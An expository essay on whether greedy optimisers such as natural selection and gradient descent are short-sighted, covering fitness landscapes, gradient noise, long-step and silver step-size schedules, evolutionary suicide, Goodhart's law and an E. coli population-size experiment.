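# Short-sightedness in greedy optimisers, and what noise does to it

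## What does it mean to call an optimiser short-sighted?

An optimiser is a procedure that searches a set of possible solutions for one with a good score. It may be a computer program, such as the routine that trains a neural network, or a process that nobody designed, such as natural selection. An optimiser is short-sighted, or myopic, if its choice of next move doesn't take into account consequences beyond some horizon. The standard example is the greedy algorithm, which at each step makes the available change that improves the score most, regardless of which later changes it makes possible or rules out.

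Evolution has a reputation for being short-sighted. In a 2026 series of posts about noisy selection on his blog, Fruit of Preterition, Charles Renshaw-Whitman sums up the common view of evolution as "a local, greedy optimizer" that cannot give up fitness now for gains later. Gradient descent, the method behind nearly all of modern machine learning, can be described the same way. How accurate this description is depends on which part of the process it refers to, and we need some terms to distinguish those parts.

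### Landscapes and greedy steps

The score comes from an objective, a function $f$ that assigns a number to every candidate solution $x$. The aim is to find the $x$ that maximises $f(x)$. Machine-learning researchers usually minimise a loss instead, but flipping the sign turns one problem into the other.

A landscape is an objective together with a rule about which candidates are neighbours. In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright imagined genotypes spread out like a map, with height standing for reproductive success. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* (Parks, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each gene has two forms and two genotypes are neighbours if a single mutation separates them. With $L$ genes there are $2^L$ genotypes, and each has $L$ neighbours, so twenty genes give about a million genotypes with only twenty neighbours each. A genotype that is higher than all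 its neighbours is a local peak, even if there is a higher one elsewhere.

Local search is search that compares only the present solution and its near neighbours. *Cover-Encodings of Fitness Landscapes*, a paper on the mathematics of such searches, gives the plainest version: draw one neighbour $z$ at random, move there if it is no worse, and otherwise stay put. Written for a score that should go up:

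$$x_{t+1} = z \ \text{ if } f(z) \ge f(x_t), \quad \text{otherwise } x_{t+1} = x_t$$

A greedy step is more demanding. The search looks at every neighbour and moves to the best:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{the neighbour } z \text{ of } x_t \text{ with the largest } f(z)$$

Local search stops when no neighbour improves on the current solution. Suppose the current solution scores 5 and its neighbours score 3, 6 and 8. Plain local search may move to either the 6 or the 8, chosen at random. Greedy search always moves to the 8, even if the 6 has a neighbour that scores 20 and the 8 has none that scores more than 8.

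A greedy search can end very quickly. Park, Neidhart and Krug (2015), in *Greedy adaptive walks on a correlated fitness landscape*, start from a result by the biologist H. Allen Orr. He found that when every genotype's fitness is an independent random draw, the average length of a greedy walk approaches only $e - 1$ steps, or about 1.72, as the number of genes, $L$, grows without limit. A walk that accepts any uphill neighbour with equal chance takes more steps, and their number grows like the logarithm of $L$. Park and colleagues point out that measured landscapes are less random than this, so 1.72 is an extreme case.

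A neural network has far too many neighbours to try one by one. Its behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$, and each of them can move up or down by any small amount. Gradient descent gets round this by computing the slope of the loss, $\nabla L$, in all directions at once and stepping downhill:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small number that sets the length of the step. Among all steps of the same very short length, the one straight down the slope lowers the loss most, so gradient descent is also greedy in this sense.

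The loss is an average over all the training examples, often billions of them, and computing its exact slope for every step would cost too much. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope from a small random batch of $B$ examples:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, g_t, \qquad g_t = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{batch}} \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. The difference between $g_t$ and the true slope is the gradient noise. Its variance shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/B$, so large batches give steadier steps. A noisy step can raise the true loss even though it lowers the loss on its own batch.

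### Natural selection as a search

Selection works on a whole population at once. Let $p_i(t)$ be the share of the population that belongs to type $i$ in generation $t$, and let $w_i$ be that type's fitness, the expected number of descendants that each member leaves in the next generation. Only fitness relative to the other types matters for the shares. If fitnesses stay constant and offspring copy their parent's type, the shares follow the replicator equation:

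$$p_i(t+1) = p_i(t)\,\frac{w_i}{\bar w(t)}, \qquad \bar w(t) = \sum_j p_j(t)\, w_j$$

A type's share of the population grows if its fitness is above the population's mean $\bar w$ and shrinks if it is below. Fruit of Preterition's *Selection As Noisy Channel*, in which Renshaw-Whitman collects known results of population genetics, points out that this is Bayes' theorem, with the old shares as prior beliefs and relative fitness as the evidence. The equation leaves out sex, which breaks up and recombines types.

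The mean fitness climbs under this rule. Put the new shares into the formula for the mean and a line of algebra gives

$$\bar w(t+1) - \bar w(t) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar w(t)}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(w)$ is the variance of fitness across the population. A variance is never negative, so the mean never falls. (It can fall in nature, for instance when the environment deteriorates, because then the $w_i$ themselves change.) The short-sightedness is visible in the replicator equation itself. Its right-hand side contains this generation's shares and this generation's fitnesses, and nothing about generation $t+2$. A type whose descendants would do splendidly in fifty generations gets no credit for that today.

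The equation also cannot produce new types, since a type with a share of zero stays at zero. Mutation supplies them, mostly as near neighbours of existing types, so the two processes together make a local search. Whether the search is also greedy depends on how many useful mutations are present at once. When useful mutations are rare, Park and colleagues explain, the population stays at a single genotype until one fitter mutant arises and spreads. That mutant is a step uphill, but not necessarily the best one available. In a large population with many mutations, several useful mutants compete and the fittest tends to win, which is close to the greedy rule. Even then, the model holds only while double mutants are rare enough to ignore, because a double mutant takes two steps at once.

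Then there is chance. A fit animal may die in a rockfall before it breeds, and an unfit one may have a lucky year. In the Wright–Fisher model, the usual idealisation, each of $N_e$ offspring draws its type at random, with the shares from the replicator equation as the odds. The realised share then scatters around the predicted share $p$ with variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N_e}$$

The effective population size $N_e$ is the size of an idealised population with the same amount of random change as the real one. Biologists call this random change genetic drift, and "drift" has that meaning here. Physicists use the word for the directed part of a motion, which is almost the opposite.

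When two types have equal shares of a population and one has a 2% fitness advantage, one generation of selection raises the fitter type's share from 50% to about 50.5%. If the effective population size $N_e$ is 100, the random scatter is typically 5 percentage points, ten times the change from selection. If $N_e$ is a million, the scatter is 0.05 points, a tenth of that change. Selection has more effect over many generations than this comparison suggests, because its changes add up while the random ones partly cancel. The noise floor of selection, meaning the size of advantage below which it cannot reliably favour the fitter type, is about $1/N_e$.

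Sampling noise in selection and gradient noise in SGD both arise because a finite sample stands in for an average. Renshaw-Whitman draws a wider parallel in a later post, *selection for selectability inductive biases in evolution*. Development turns a genome into a body, which the environment scores, much as a network's architecture turns its parameters into behaviour, which the loss scores. He adds that the noise in the two cases comes from different sources. Another difference is that a population contains many genotypes, some of which can do badly while others carry on, whereas an ordinary training run moves a single set of parameters.

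### What exactly is short-sighted?

People use the word "myopic" for several different things. Abram Demski, an AI alignment theorist, wrote about the confusion in *IID vs Myopia* (2019). When a commenter complained that the post never defined its main term, he replied that he had been using it as a "focusing object" for a cluster of ideas that included greedy algorithms. Here the term means only that consequences beyond a stated horizon get no weight, which leaves open whose horizon is meant.

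Short-sightedness may refer to the horizon of the **update rule**, which is how many steps ahead the rule looks when choosing the next one. Greedy search looks one step ahead. A rule that tried every sequence of three steps before taking the first would look three steps ahead, and in the example above it would find the 20 that lies beyond the 6.

The **objective** has its own horizon, which is how far into the future outcomes count towards the score. Demski defines this precisely for a system that makes a series of decisions and receives a series of rewards, using $a(n,i)$ for the weight that decision $n$ should give to reward $i$. In what he calls absolute myopia, $a(n,i)$ is 1 when $i = n$ and 0 otherwise, so only the next reward counts for each decision. In episodic myopia, the weight is 1 for every reward within the same episode, such as one game, and 0 outside it. Exponential discounting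 sets $a(n,i) = c^{\,i-n}$ for present and later rewards, with $c$ below 1. If $c$ is 0.9, a reward ten decisions away counts for about 35% of an immediate one; if $c$ is 0.99, it counts for about 90%. Discounted weights shrink but never reach zero, so such an objective is better described as impatient than as myopic.

An optimiser's rule and its objective can differ in how short-sighted they are. A program that learns chess by gradient descent on the results of whole games has a short-sighted rule, but its objective depends on how the game ends. A computer that could check every possible setting of a network's parameters and pick the one that best predicts the next word of a text would not be greedy, but its objective would be completely short-sighted, because the score treats each word as a separate guess.

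Finally, short-sightedness can describe how far ahead the **system that the optimiser produces**, such as a trained network or an evolved animal, plans or provides. Clark's nutcracker, a bird of the crow family, buries pine seeds in late summer and autumn and digs them up through the winter and spring. Burying a seed takes time and means giving up a meal today for a benefit months later. Natural selection produced this habit without foresight. In each generation, birds that stored somewhat more food survived the winter somewhat more often and left more young, so the habit spread as the replicator equation describes.

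The example works because selection's horizon is one generation, which is long compared with the time between burying a seed and eating it. Fitness counts descendants, and a bird that starves in February leaves none, so fitness already reflects whether the bird survives the winter. It would be much harder for selection to favour a habit that left every bird with fewer offspring now and benefited the lineage only after a hundred generations. Burying seeds also doesn't prove that the bird has winter in mind, since an inherited urge to bury them as the days shorten would have the same effect.

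| | What the horizon measures | In natural selection | In training a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update rule | Steps of the search | One generation's change in shares | One small change to the parameters |
| Objective | Time that the score covers | Descendants in the next generation | The next word, or a whole game |
| Resulting system | Time that its behaviour provides for | A winter, for a bird that stores seeds | Anything from one word to a long plan |

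Blunt processes often shape cleverer ones. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as two nested loops. The outer loop is slow and driven by hard facts such as death or bankruptcy, while the inner loop learns quickly but may learn the wrong thing. The outer loop's horizon does not determine the inner loop's. Renshaw-Whitman also distinguishes the two. He coined "hyperopic", the opposite of myopic, for selection that in effect favours long-run success over short-run gain, and he applies it only to the optimiser. The term does not directly describe mesa-optimisers, which are trained systems that carry out their own searches.

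### Where noise comes in

Can an optimiser that always takes the step with the best immediate result ever incur a loss to reach a larger gain later? If its steps are noisy, does the noise reduce, reverse or worsen this short-sightedness?

Population geneticists, optimisation theorists and machine-learning researchers have each worked on parts of this, mostly separately. Renshaw-Whitman's 2026 posts combine the parts into one argument about greed, noise and the long run. He claims only that effects of this kind can exist in principle. In a reply to a reader of the later post, he says that selection favours future adaptability over present fitness only in "weird regimes".

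Noise could let a search wander. Parks and colleagues list genetic drift as one thing that can move a population off a low peak, and a badly estimated slope might do the same for a network. Noise could also preserve a trait that initially lowers fitness. If the reduction is below the noise floor, selection removes the trait slowly or not at all, and the trait may still be there when it becomes beneficial. In both cases selection still favours the short-run winner and the noise only interferes with selection, so the same noise can just as easily push a population off a good peak or preserve a trait that never becomes beneficial. Finally, noise could change which type selection favours. When fitness itself varies from one generation to the next, the type with the highest average fitness can lose in the long run to one whose fitness varies less.

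## Why can a greedy step not pay now for a later gain?

The standard argument against greedy search needs only three facts about the rule:

1. It compares the present solution with its neighbours and with nothing else.
2. It compares them by their present scores, so whatever lies beyond a neighbour counts for nothing.
3. It rejects every neighbour that scores worse than the present solution.

A greedy search rejects any step that lowers the score, so it can't pass through a worse solution to reach a better one, however small the loss and however large the later gain. The same is true of plain local search, which also rejects steps that lower the score.

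Consider four types of organism in a row, with their fitnesses in brackets. A single mutation separates each type from the next:

$$D\,(1.03)\;\leftrightarrow\;A\,(1.00)\;\leftrightarrow\;B\,(0.99)\;\leftrightarrow\;C\,(1.10)$$

A greedy search that starts at A moves to D and stops there, because D's only neighbour is A. The best type, C, is two mutations from A, but the path to it goes through B, which is 1% less fit than A. A search that looked two steps ahead would move to B despite the loss, because the path through B reaches a fitness of 1.10 and no other two-step path ends above 1.03.

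The move to D also makes C harder to reach. A search has to give up 0.01 to reach B from A, but 0.04 to reach it from D. A search that accepted losses of up to 0.02 per step could cross from A to C, but once at D it would be stuck, because even the step back to A loses 0.03.

Natural selection removes B only gradually. Under the replicator equation, a small group of B carriers still has 37% of its original share after 100 generations in a population of A, compared with 2% in a population of D. In the meantime, one of the carriers may produce a C mutant, which is one way a population can cross a valley by chance.

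### Is there a way round?

The argument shows only that the search never passes through a worse point, so it could still reach C by a route that avoids one. The landscape in the example has no such route because B is C's only neighbour. Suppose we add a fifth type, E, with fitness 1.00, which is a neighbour of both A and C. Plain local search accepts ties, so it can now get from A to C without any loss. It does so in one run out of three, because from A it is equally likely to move to D, where it gets stuck, or to E, and from E it is equally likely to go back to A or on to C.

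The strictly greedy search still moves to D every time, and would do so even if E had a fitness of 1.02. It can therefore miss a peak that it could reach without crossing a valley.

Biologists call a connected set of genotypes with equal fitness a neutral network. For example, the three-letter codes CUA and UUA both stand for the amino acid leucine, so a mutation from one to the other leaves the protein unchanged. A single mutation can turn UUA into a code for phenylalanine, a different amino acid, but no single mutation does this to CUA. A lineage that wanders between equivalent codes thus comes within one mutation of proteins that were further away before. In *Fruit of Preterition*, Renshaw-Whitman says that most directions in genome space are effectively neutral, and that the same holds for the parameters of a neural network. In his example, an organism can carry four or five copies of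 a gene if a long genome is only a slight burden, and evolution can later adapt one copy to a new use while the others keep doing the old job.

More dimensions mean more neighbours, and a peak has to be higher than all of them. If every genotype's fitness were an independent random draw, a genotype with $L$ neighbours would be a peak with probability $1/(L+1)$, which is one in three for two neighbours and one in 21 for twenty. But a random landscape with twenty genes still has about 50,000 peaks among its million genotypes, and Orr's very short greedy walks take place on landscapes of this kind. High dimension alone evidently doesn't keep a greedy search from getting stuck. The landscape also needs some order, so that the neighbours of a good genotype tend to be good too.

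Real landscapes have some order, and biologists have mapped small parts of several. They often study dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. *How far can you go*, a review of protein landscapes, describes work by D'Costa and colleagues, who found extensive epistasis in DHFR, meaning that a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. Even so, evolution could reach the highest peak from most starting sequences. The review also describes a map by Papkou, Wagner and colleagues of more than 260,000 variants of the enzyme in the bacterium *E. coli*. Only 6.8% were viable with the drug present, so any path around a valley has to stay within that small fraction.

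A rugged landscape, one with many peaks and valleys, need not be hard to climb. *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability* compares the landscapes that nine sites in an antibody form when a tenth site is fixed in its original state and when it is fixed in its mutated state. Mutating one heavily interacting site made the landscape more rugged but its highest point easier to reach.

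Other maps are less encouraging. In *Fitness Trade-Offs in the Evolution of Dihydrofolate Reductase and Drug Resistance*, Costanzo, Brown and Hartl (2011) put the malaria parasite's version of DHFR into yeast and worked out the likely routes to resistance against the drug chlorcycloguanil. They found several peaks, and some highly resistant variants were less likely to evolve than others. In *Predictable properties of fitness landscapes induced by adaptational tradeoffs*, Das, Direito and colleagues (2020) built a model from measurements of how *E. coli* strains respond to antibiotics. Its landscape is nearly smooth at low and high doses and very rugged in between, so a valley at one dose may not exist at another.

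These maps support the claim that when one route crosses a valley, another often goes around it. They don't show that greedy search would find the other route. A peak counts as accessible if some path without a downward step leads to it, but greedy search may take a different path, as it does in the example with E. The maps also cover only a few sites in single proteins, so they provide little evidence about changes that need many genes to alter together.

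### When greed is enough

If a landscape has a single peak and no level ground, every uphill path ends at that peak, so greedy search always finds it. In the simplest case, each gene contributes to fitness independently. With twenty such genes, greedy search corrects the most harmful one first, then the next most harmful, and reaches the peak in at most twenty steps.

There is also a large class of problems where greedy choice can miss the best answer but never by much. Suppose the task is to choose $k$ items from a list, and the score of a set never falls when an item joins it. Suppose also that returns diminish: an item adds at least as much to a small set $S$ as to any larger set $T$ that contains $S$. Mathematicians call such a score submodular:

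$$f(S \cup \{v\}) - f(S) \;\ge\; f(T \cup \{v\}) - f(T) \quad \text{whenever } S \subseteq T \text{ and } v \notin T$$

Let $F^*$ be the best score that any $k$ items can reach, and let $G_i$ be the greedy score after $i$ choices, starting from zero. Adding all $k$ items of the best set to the greedy set would bring the score to at least $F^*$. Because returns diminish, the gains that these items offer one at a time must add up to at least the remaining gap, $F^* - G_i$. At least one of them therefore offers a $k$-th of the gap or more, and the greedy choice is at least as good as that one. Each choice leaves at most a fraction $1 - 1/k$ of the gap, so

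$$G_k \;\ge\; \left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^k\right] F^* \;\ge\; \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right) F^* \;\approx\; 0.63\, F^*$$

Say a company can build two radio masts to serve twelve villages. Site P would cover villages 1 to 6 and site Q villages 7 to 12. Site R would cover seven villages, four of P's and three of Q's. The greedy method picks R and then Q, which covers ten villages, while P and Q together would cover all twelve. That is 83% of the best result, and the method is guaranteed to reach at least 75% with two choices.

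Greedy search does badly when one change is useful only after another has been made. Diminishing returns rule out such changes. In the landscape with the valley, the mutation that turns B into C adds 0.11. Under diminishing returns, it would add at least 0.11 to A, so a search at A would take it straight away.

### What greed costs on a smooth bowl

A greedy search that is sure to arrive may still take longer than it needs to. Take the loss

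$$f(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x^2 + 10y^2\right)$$

with its single minimum at $(0,0)$, and start gradient descent from $(1,1)$, where the loss is 5.5. The slope fixes the direction of each step and leaves only the length $\eta$ to choose. A step multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta$ and $y$ by $1-10\eta$. The greedy choice, which textbooks call exact line search, is the length that makes the loss after this step as small as possible.

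| Step lengths | Loss after one step | Loss after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: 0.1009, then 0.9182 | 0.4046 | 0.0298 |
| 0.1, then 1 | 0.4050 | 0 |
| 1, then 0.1 | 405 | 0 |

A step of 0.1 removes the error in $y$ completely, and a step of 1 then removes the error in $x$. The greedy first step is slightly longer than 0.1 because the extra progress in $x$ lowers the loss more than the small overshoot in $y$ raises it. The resulting loss is 0.0004 lower than after a step of 0.1, but $y$ is left at −0.009 instead of 0. A second step of length 1 would multiply that remainder by −9, so the greedy second step is shorter and removes neither error completely. After two greedy steps, $x$ and $y$ both equal 0.0736. This is a scaled-down copy of the starting point, so the same pattern repeats. Each pair of steps cuts the loss to about 0.5% of its previous value, but the loss never reaches zero.

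The last row shows the same two step lengths in the opposite order. The long step comes first and raises the loss from 5.5 to 405, and the short step then brings it to exactly zero. A rule that rejects any step that raises the loss would reject the long step, so it could not take this route.

### Schedules of long steps

The lengths 0.1 and 1 work because they match the two curvatures of this bowl, 10 and 1. In 1953 David Young found the best sequence of lengths for quadratic losses whose curvatures are known only to lie within some range. *Stepsize Hedging* (Altschuler and Parrilo, 2026) explains that his lengths can make gradient descent diverge on other convex functions. (A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, so it has no separate valleys.) Until Jason Altschuler's master's thesis in 2018, nobody had shown that varying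 the lengths could improve on the textbook rate for convex functions in general.

The textbook method greedily picks the step length that guarantees the most progress in one iteration, then repeats it. Altschuler and Parrilo give an example where the curvature lies between 1 and 4. The best single step has length 2/5 and shrinks the distance to the minimum to at most 0.6 of what it was, so two such steps shrink it to at most 0.36. A step of 1/3 guarantees only 0.67, and a step of 1/2 guarantees no progress, because where the curvature is 4 it overshoots to the same distance on the other side. Yet a step of 1/3 followed by one of 1/2 guarantees 0.33, which is better than the 0.36 from two steps of 2/5.

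The short step does badly where the loss is gently curved, the long step does badly where it is steeply curved, and a convex function cannot change its curvature freely enough to be the worst case for both in turn. Altschuler and Parrilo call this hedging. An analysis that bounds each step separately and multiplies the results would give 0.67 for the pair and would not show the gain from combining them. In their earlier paper, *Acceleration by Stepsize Hedging I* (2023), they call such step-by-step analysis, including that of exact line search, "provably too shortsighted". They also note that the order matters outside the quadratic case, where the guarantee no longer holds if the two steps are reversed.

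Longer schedules gain more. Let $M$ be the largest curvature and measure step lengths in units of $1/M$. A step shorter than 2 never raises the loss of a convex function, but a longer one may. Grimmer (2023), in *Provably Faster Gradient Descent via Long Steps*, studied repeating patterns that include steps well above 2. One alternates between 2.9 and 1.5, and another has 127 steps, most of them short and one of length 370. He proved that the error after $T$ steps is at most about $MR^2/(\bar h T)$, where $R$ bounds the distance to the minimum and $\bar h$ is essentially the average step length. The value of $\bar h$ is 2.2 for the pair and 5.8 for the long pattern. On randomly generated least-squares problems, the speed-up was roughly proportional to $\bar h$.

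These bounds alone don't prove that long steps beat constant ones. Grimmer mentions sharper proofs for constant steps between 1 and 2, which lower the constant-step bound to about $MR^2/(8T)$. An error that shrinks faster than $1/T$ would prove it, and two groups obtained such a rate within weeks of each other in September 2023. Grimmer, Shu and Wang (2023), in *Accelerated Gradient Descent via Long Steps*, proved a rate of $1/T^{1.0564}$. Altschuler and Parrilo's silver schedule has a faster rate, and *Acceleration by Stepsize Hedging II* (2023) applies it to smooth convex functions in general.

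The silver schedule takes its name from the silver ratio, $\rho = 1 + \sqrt 2 \approx 2.414$. It starts with a single step of $\sqrt 2$. To lengthen it, one writes the existing schedule twice and puts one new, longer step in the middle:

$$h_{2n+1} = \left[\,h_n,\; 1 + \rho^{\,k-1},\; h_n\,\right], \qquad n = 2^k - 1$$

The first seven steps are 1.41, 2, 1.41, 3.41, 1.41, 2 and 1.41. In a schedule of 63 steps, the longest is about 35. On the steepest bowl allowed, the first three steps cut the loss to 3% of its starting value. The step of 3.41 then multiplies the loss by almost six, to 17%, and the next three steps bring it down to 0.5%. On a long gentle slope, the step of 3.41 moves farther than two short ones.

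The rate follows from the total length of the steps. The steps in a schedule of $2^k - 1$ steps add up to $\rho^k - 1$, where $\rho \approx 2.414$, so doubling the number of steps multiplies the total length by about $\rho$. The total length of $n$ steps therefore grows like $n^{\log_2 \rho} \approx n^{1.2716}$, and the error shrinks at the same rate.

| Step lengths | Error after $n$ steps | Increase in steps for a thousandth of the error |
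|---|---|---|
| Constant | $n^{-1}$ | 1,000 times |
| Varying, guaranteed at every stopping time | $n^{-1.1195}$ | 480 times |
| Varying, for a stopping time fixed in advance | $n^{-1.2716}$ | 230 times |
| Nesterov's method, which adds momentum | $n^{-2}$ | 32 times |

Later papers improved the constant in front of the silver rate and extended the rate to schedules of any length. Altschuler and Parrilo had conjectured that the exponent was the best possible, and *Silver Rate Is (Almost) Optimal for Gradient Descent* (Ye and Liu, September 2026) proved this for non-negative steps fixed in advance. It also proved that 1.1195 is the best possible exponent for a single endless schedule that has to give a good result whenever the run stops. A fixed stopping time allows a better rate because a long step can raise the loss if later steps have time to lower it again. Momentum, which carries part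 of the earlier movement into each step, does better than any of these schedules, but it changes the update rule.

Each step of a silver schedule still follows the present slope and uses no information about what comes later. Mathematicians planned ahead when they chose the step lengths for the whole run. Grimmer adds that his results cover only convex problems with exact slopes. People have also used occasional long steps to train neural networks, where neither condition holds.

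### Gains that end in extinction

In the cases so far, a greedy search missed or delayed an improvement. A search can also reach disaster through steps that each count as an improvement. In biology the extreme case is evolutionary suicide, in which selection drives a viable population to extinction. *Evolutionary suicide of prey* (Vitale and Kisdi, 2018) traces the earliest example to a 1994 model by Matsuda and Abrams, in which a prey species evolves its foraging effort until it dies out.

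Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, analyse a species that lives off a renewable resource. A mutant with harvesting intensity $s'$ has the growth rate

$$r(s') = e\,s' N - d$$

where $N$ is the average amount of the resource, $e$ is the efficiency with which consumers turn food into offspring, and $d$ is a death rate that all consumers share. Whatever the value of $N$, the mutant that harvests more grows faster, so selection always raises the intensity. But the resource cannot sustain itself below a certain density. In one version of the model, both species collapse when the intensity passes about 4.28.

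Here the individual's interest conflicts with the population's, as in any tragedy of the commons. Parvinen and Dieckmann's other model shows that extinction can happen even under the simplest kind of selection, where the fitness ratio between two types stays the same however common each of them is. The size of the population follows

$$N_{t+1} = s\,N_t^2\, e^{-N_t}$$

The squared term reflects the difficulty of finding a mate when the population is small, and the exponential reflects crowding when it is large. A type with a larger $s$ always outgrows one with a smaller $s$, so $s$ keeps rising. The population swings more and more widely until it dies out at $s \approx 19.63$.

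Below this threshold, at $s = 19$, a population of size 2 grows to 10.3 in one generation and then crashes to 0.069. The survivors leave 1.2 offspring each, and the population recovers. Above the threshold, at $s = 20$, it grows to 10.8 and crashes to 0.047. The survivors are so sparse that they leave only 0.89 offspring each, and every later generation is smaller. The type with $s = 20$ has a 5% advantage over the type with $s = 19$ in every generation, including the last. The replicator equation does not capture this danger because it contains only the types' shares, not the population's size.

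Experiments with bacteria have come close to this. When the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* starves, its cells gather into clumps, where a few turn into spores. Some mutants, called cheaters, produce few spores on their own but more than their share when mixed with normal cells. Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, put cheaters and normal cells through repeated cycles of starvation and regrowth, and some of the cheaters drove themselves extinct.

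Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024), in *Putting theory to the test*, grew *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* on gelatin, which the cells can use only if some of them release a protein-digesting enzyme. Fresh medium constantly flowed in and culture flowed out, so a population that stopped growing would wash away. Populations of enzyme producers stayed dense, but they collapsed when the researchers added mutants that don't make the enzyme. The experiment shows that selection can spread such a mutant until the population collapses, but not how often this would start on its own, because the researchers introduced the mutants themselves.

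Nobody knows how common evolutionary suicide is in nature. *Approaches to Macroevolution* lists some candidates, such as large body size in mammals and self-fertilisation in plants, which may help individuals while making their species more likely to die out. Parvinen and Dieckmann point out that many species have gone extinct, but it is hard to tell from fossils whether adaptation was the cause.

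They also list several things that can prevent it. Harvesting more or growing faster may also harm the individual directly, so that selection stops before the threshold. If individuals live in small groups of relatives, those who overuse a resource mostly harm their own kin, and selection may then favour restraint. Chance can also help. According to *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation*, selection in a large, isolated population of soil microbes always works against making a shared enzyme, but in a small population cheaters may by chance fail to spread. Direct harm and the presence of relatives work differently from chance, since both make some of the later damage count in the fitness that selection acts on now.

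## Is this a case of Goodhart's law?

In Parvinen and Dieckmann's models, selection for faster growth helps a population up to a point and then destroys it. Economists know a similar pattern in measures used as targets. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A more familiar wording is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits that version to Strathern (1997) and gives an example from French-colonial Hanoi, where a rat extermination programme paid a bounty for each tail. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats, which could then breed more rats.

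For a greedy search, the measure would be the immediate gain and the target would be long-run success.

### Four ways a measure can fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failures.

A regressional failure happens because the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best. Similarly, a mutation with a large immediate gain may lead to a low peak. Suppose that first gains and final heights both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5. A mutation whose gain is two standard deviations above average then leads, on average, to a final height only one standard deviation above average. Even so, the mutation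 with the largest gain still has the highest expected final height.

In an extremal failure, optimisation moves the system out of the range where the measure tracked the goal. Evolutionary suicide fits this well. In Parvinen and Dieckmann's second model, a population needs a growth factor $s$ of at least 2.72 to persist. At first, faster growth means a larger population, which settles at a size of about 1.5 when $s$ is 3 and about 2.5 when $s$ is 5. Once $s$ reaches about 6.7, the population no longer settles at a steady size, and at much higher values it dies out.

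The other two kinds fit less well. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes causal failure as a case where the link between measure and goal is not causal, so changing one may not change the other. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle up doesn't prevent one. An immediate gain in fitness, however, is itself an improvement. Adversarial failure requires someone who games the measure, as the rat catchers did. The cheaters among the soil bacteria benefit at their population's expense, but a mutation has no aims, so it can't game a measure.

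The regressional and extremal kinds differ in what happens when the measure is optimised harder. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how the discrepancy between measure and goal is distributed. If very large discrepancies are common enough, the most extreme scores come mostly from the discrepancy, and optimising the measure can be counter-productive.

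### Does natural selection have a target to miss?

There is a good case for applying Goodhart's law to natural selection. The number of offspring in the next generation is usually a fair guide to how a lineage will do later, since a type that leaves none dies out. But selection acts only on that number, and under enough pressure it can stop being a good guide to the lineage's later success, as happens in evolutionary suicide.

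But the Hanoi government wanted fewer rats and chose tails to stand for dead rats, whereas nobody chose next-generation offspring to stand for long-run success. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* imagines someone who builds a toy ecology of foxes and rabbits and is annoyed when the foxes eat all the rabbits and starve. The builder would step in and restrain the foxes' breeding. Real foxes have no builder, so their starvation isn't the failure of anyone's plan.

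The choice of goal also depends on the scale an observer cares about. In *Natural selection at multiple scales*, Frank (2025) analyses how selection acts on traits at several scales, often with opposing consequences. A trait that ruins a population may be a success for the individuals that carry it while the population lasts.

Goodhart's law therefore applies to natural selection only relative to a goal that an observer chooses. A biologist can still test it by choosing fitness after 500 generations as the goal and measuring whether populations under stronger selection for immediate gain score lower. A purely regressional failure of the bell-curve kind would make long-term fitness under stronger selection lower than expected, but not lower than under weaker selection.

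### Small populations that overtake large ones

Comparing large and small populations is one way to test this, because large ones follow the greedy rule more closely. On a landscape with several peaks, a large population might therefore reach a lower final fitness than a small one.

Rozen, Habets and colleagues (2008), in *Heterogeneous Adaptive Trajectories of Small Populations on Complex Fitness Landscapes*, tried this with the bacterium *E. coli*. They grew small populations in 0.1 millilitres of medium and large ones in 4.8 millilitres, with effective sizes of about 500,000 and 25 million. One medium was simple, with glucose as the only carbon source, and the other was a diluted broth with many nutrients. Each day they moved a thousandth of every culture to fresh medium, which allowed about ten generations of growth. After 500 generations they let samples from 24 small and six large populations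 in each medium compete against the ancestral strain.

The large populations had gained more fitness on average in the simple medium (P = 0.006), but the small populations had gained more in the broth (P = 0.0015). The small populations also differed more from one another in the broth than the large ones did.

Rozen and colleagues then followed twelve of the small populations and all six large ones as they evolved in the broth. Three small populations finished above the best large one. At generation 100, these three had been behind the other nine small populations, as we would expect if a modest first gain can lead to a higher peak. But the researchers singled them out because they finished high, and the best of twelve varied populations will often beat the best of six similar ones. The difference in averages isn't affected by this selection.

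A larger uncertainty is whether the broth has a rugged landscape. Rozen and colleagues assumed that it does but could not measure it, and they acknowledge that some of the divergence may have come from bacteria specialising on different nutrients. *Experimental evolution with E. coli in diverse resource environments* describes an experiment on how resources affect divergence, in which 42 populations evolved under seven feeding regimes for 2,000 generations. Populations diverged most when their resources fluctuated over time, so a mixture of nutrients is at best a rough stand-in for a landscape with many peaks.

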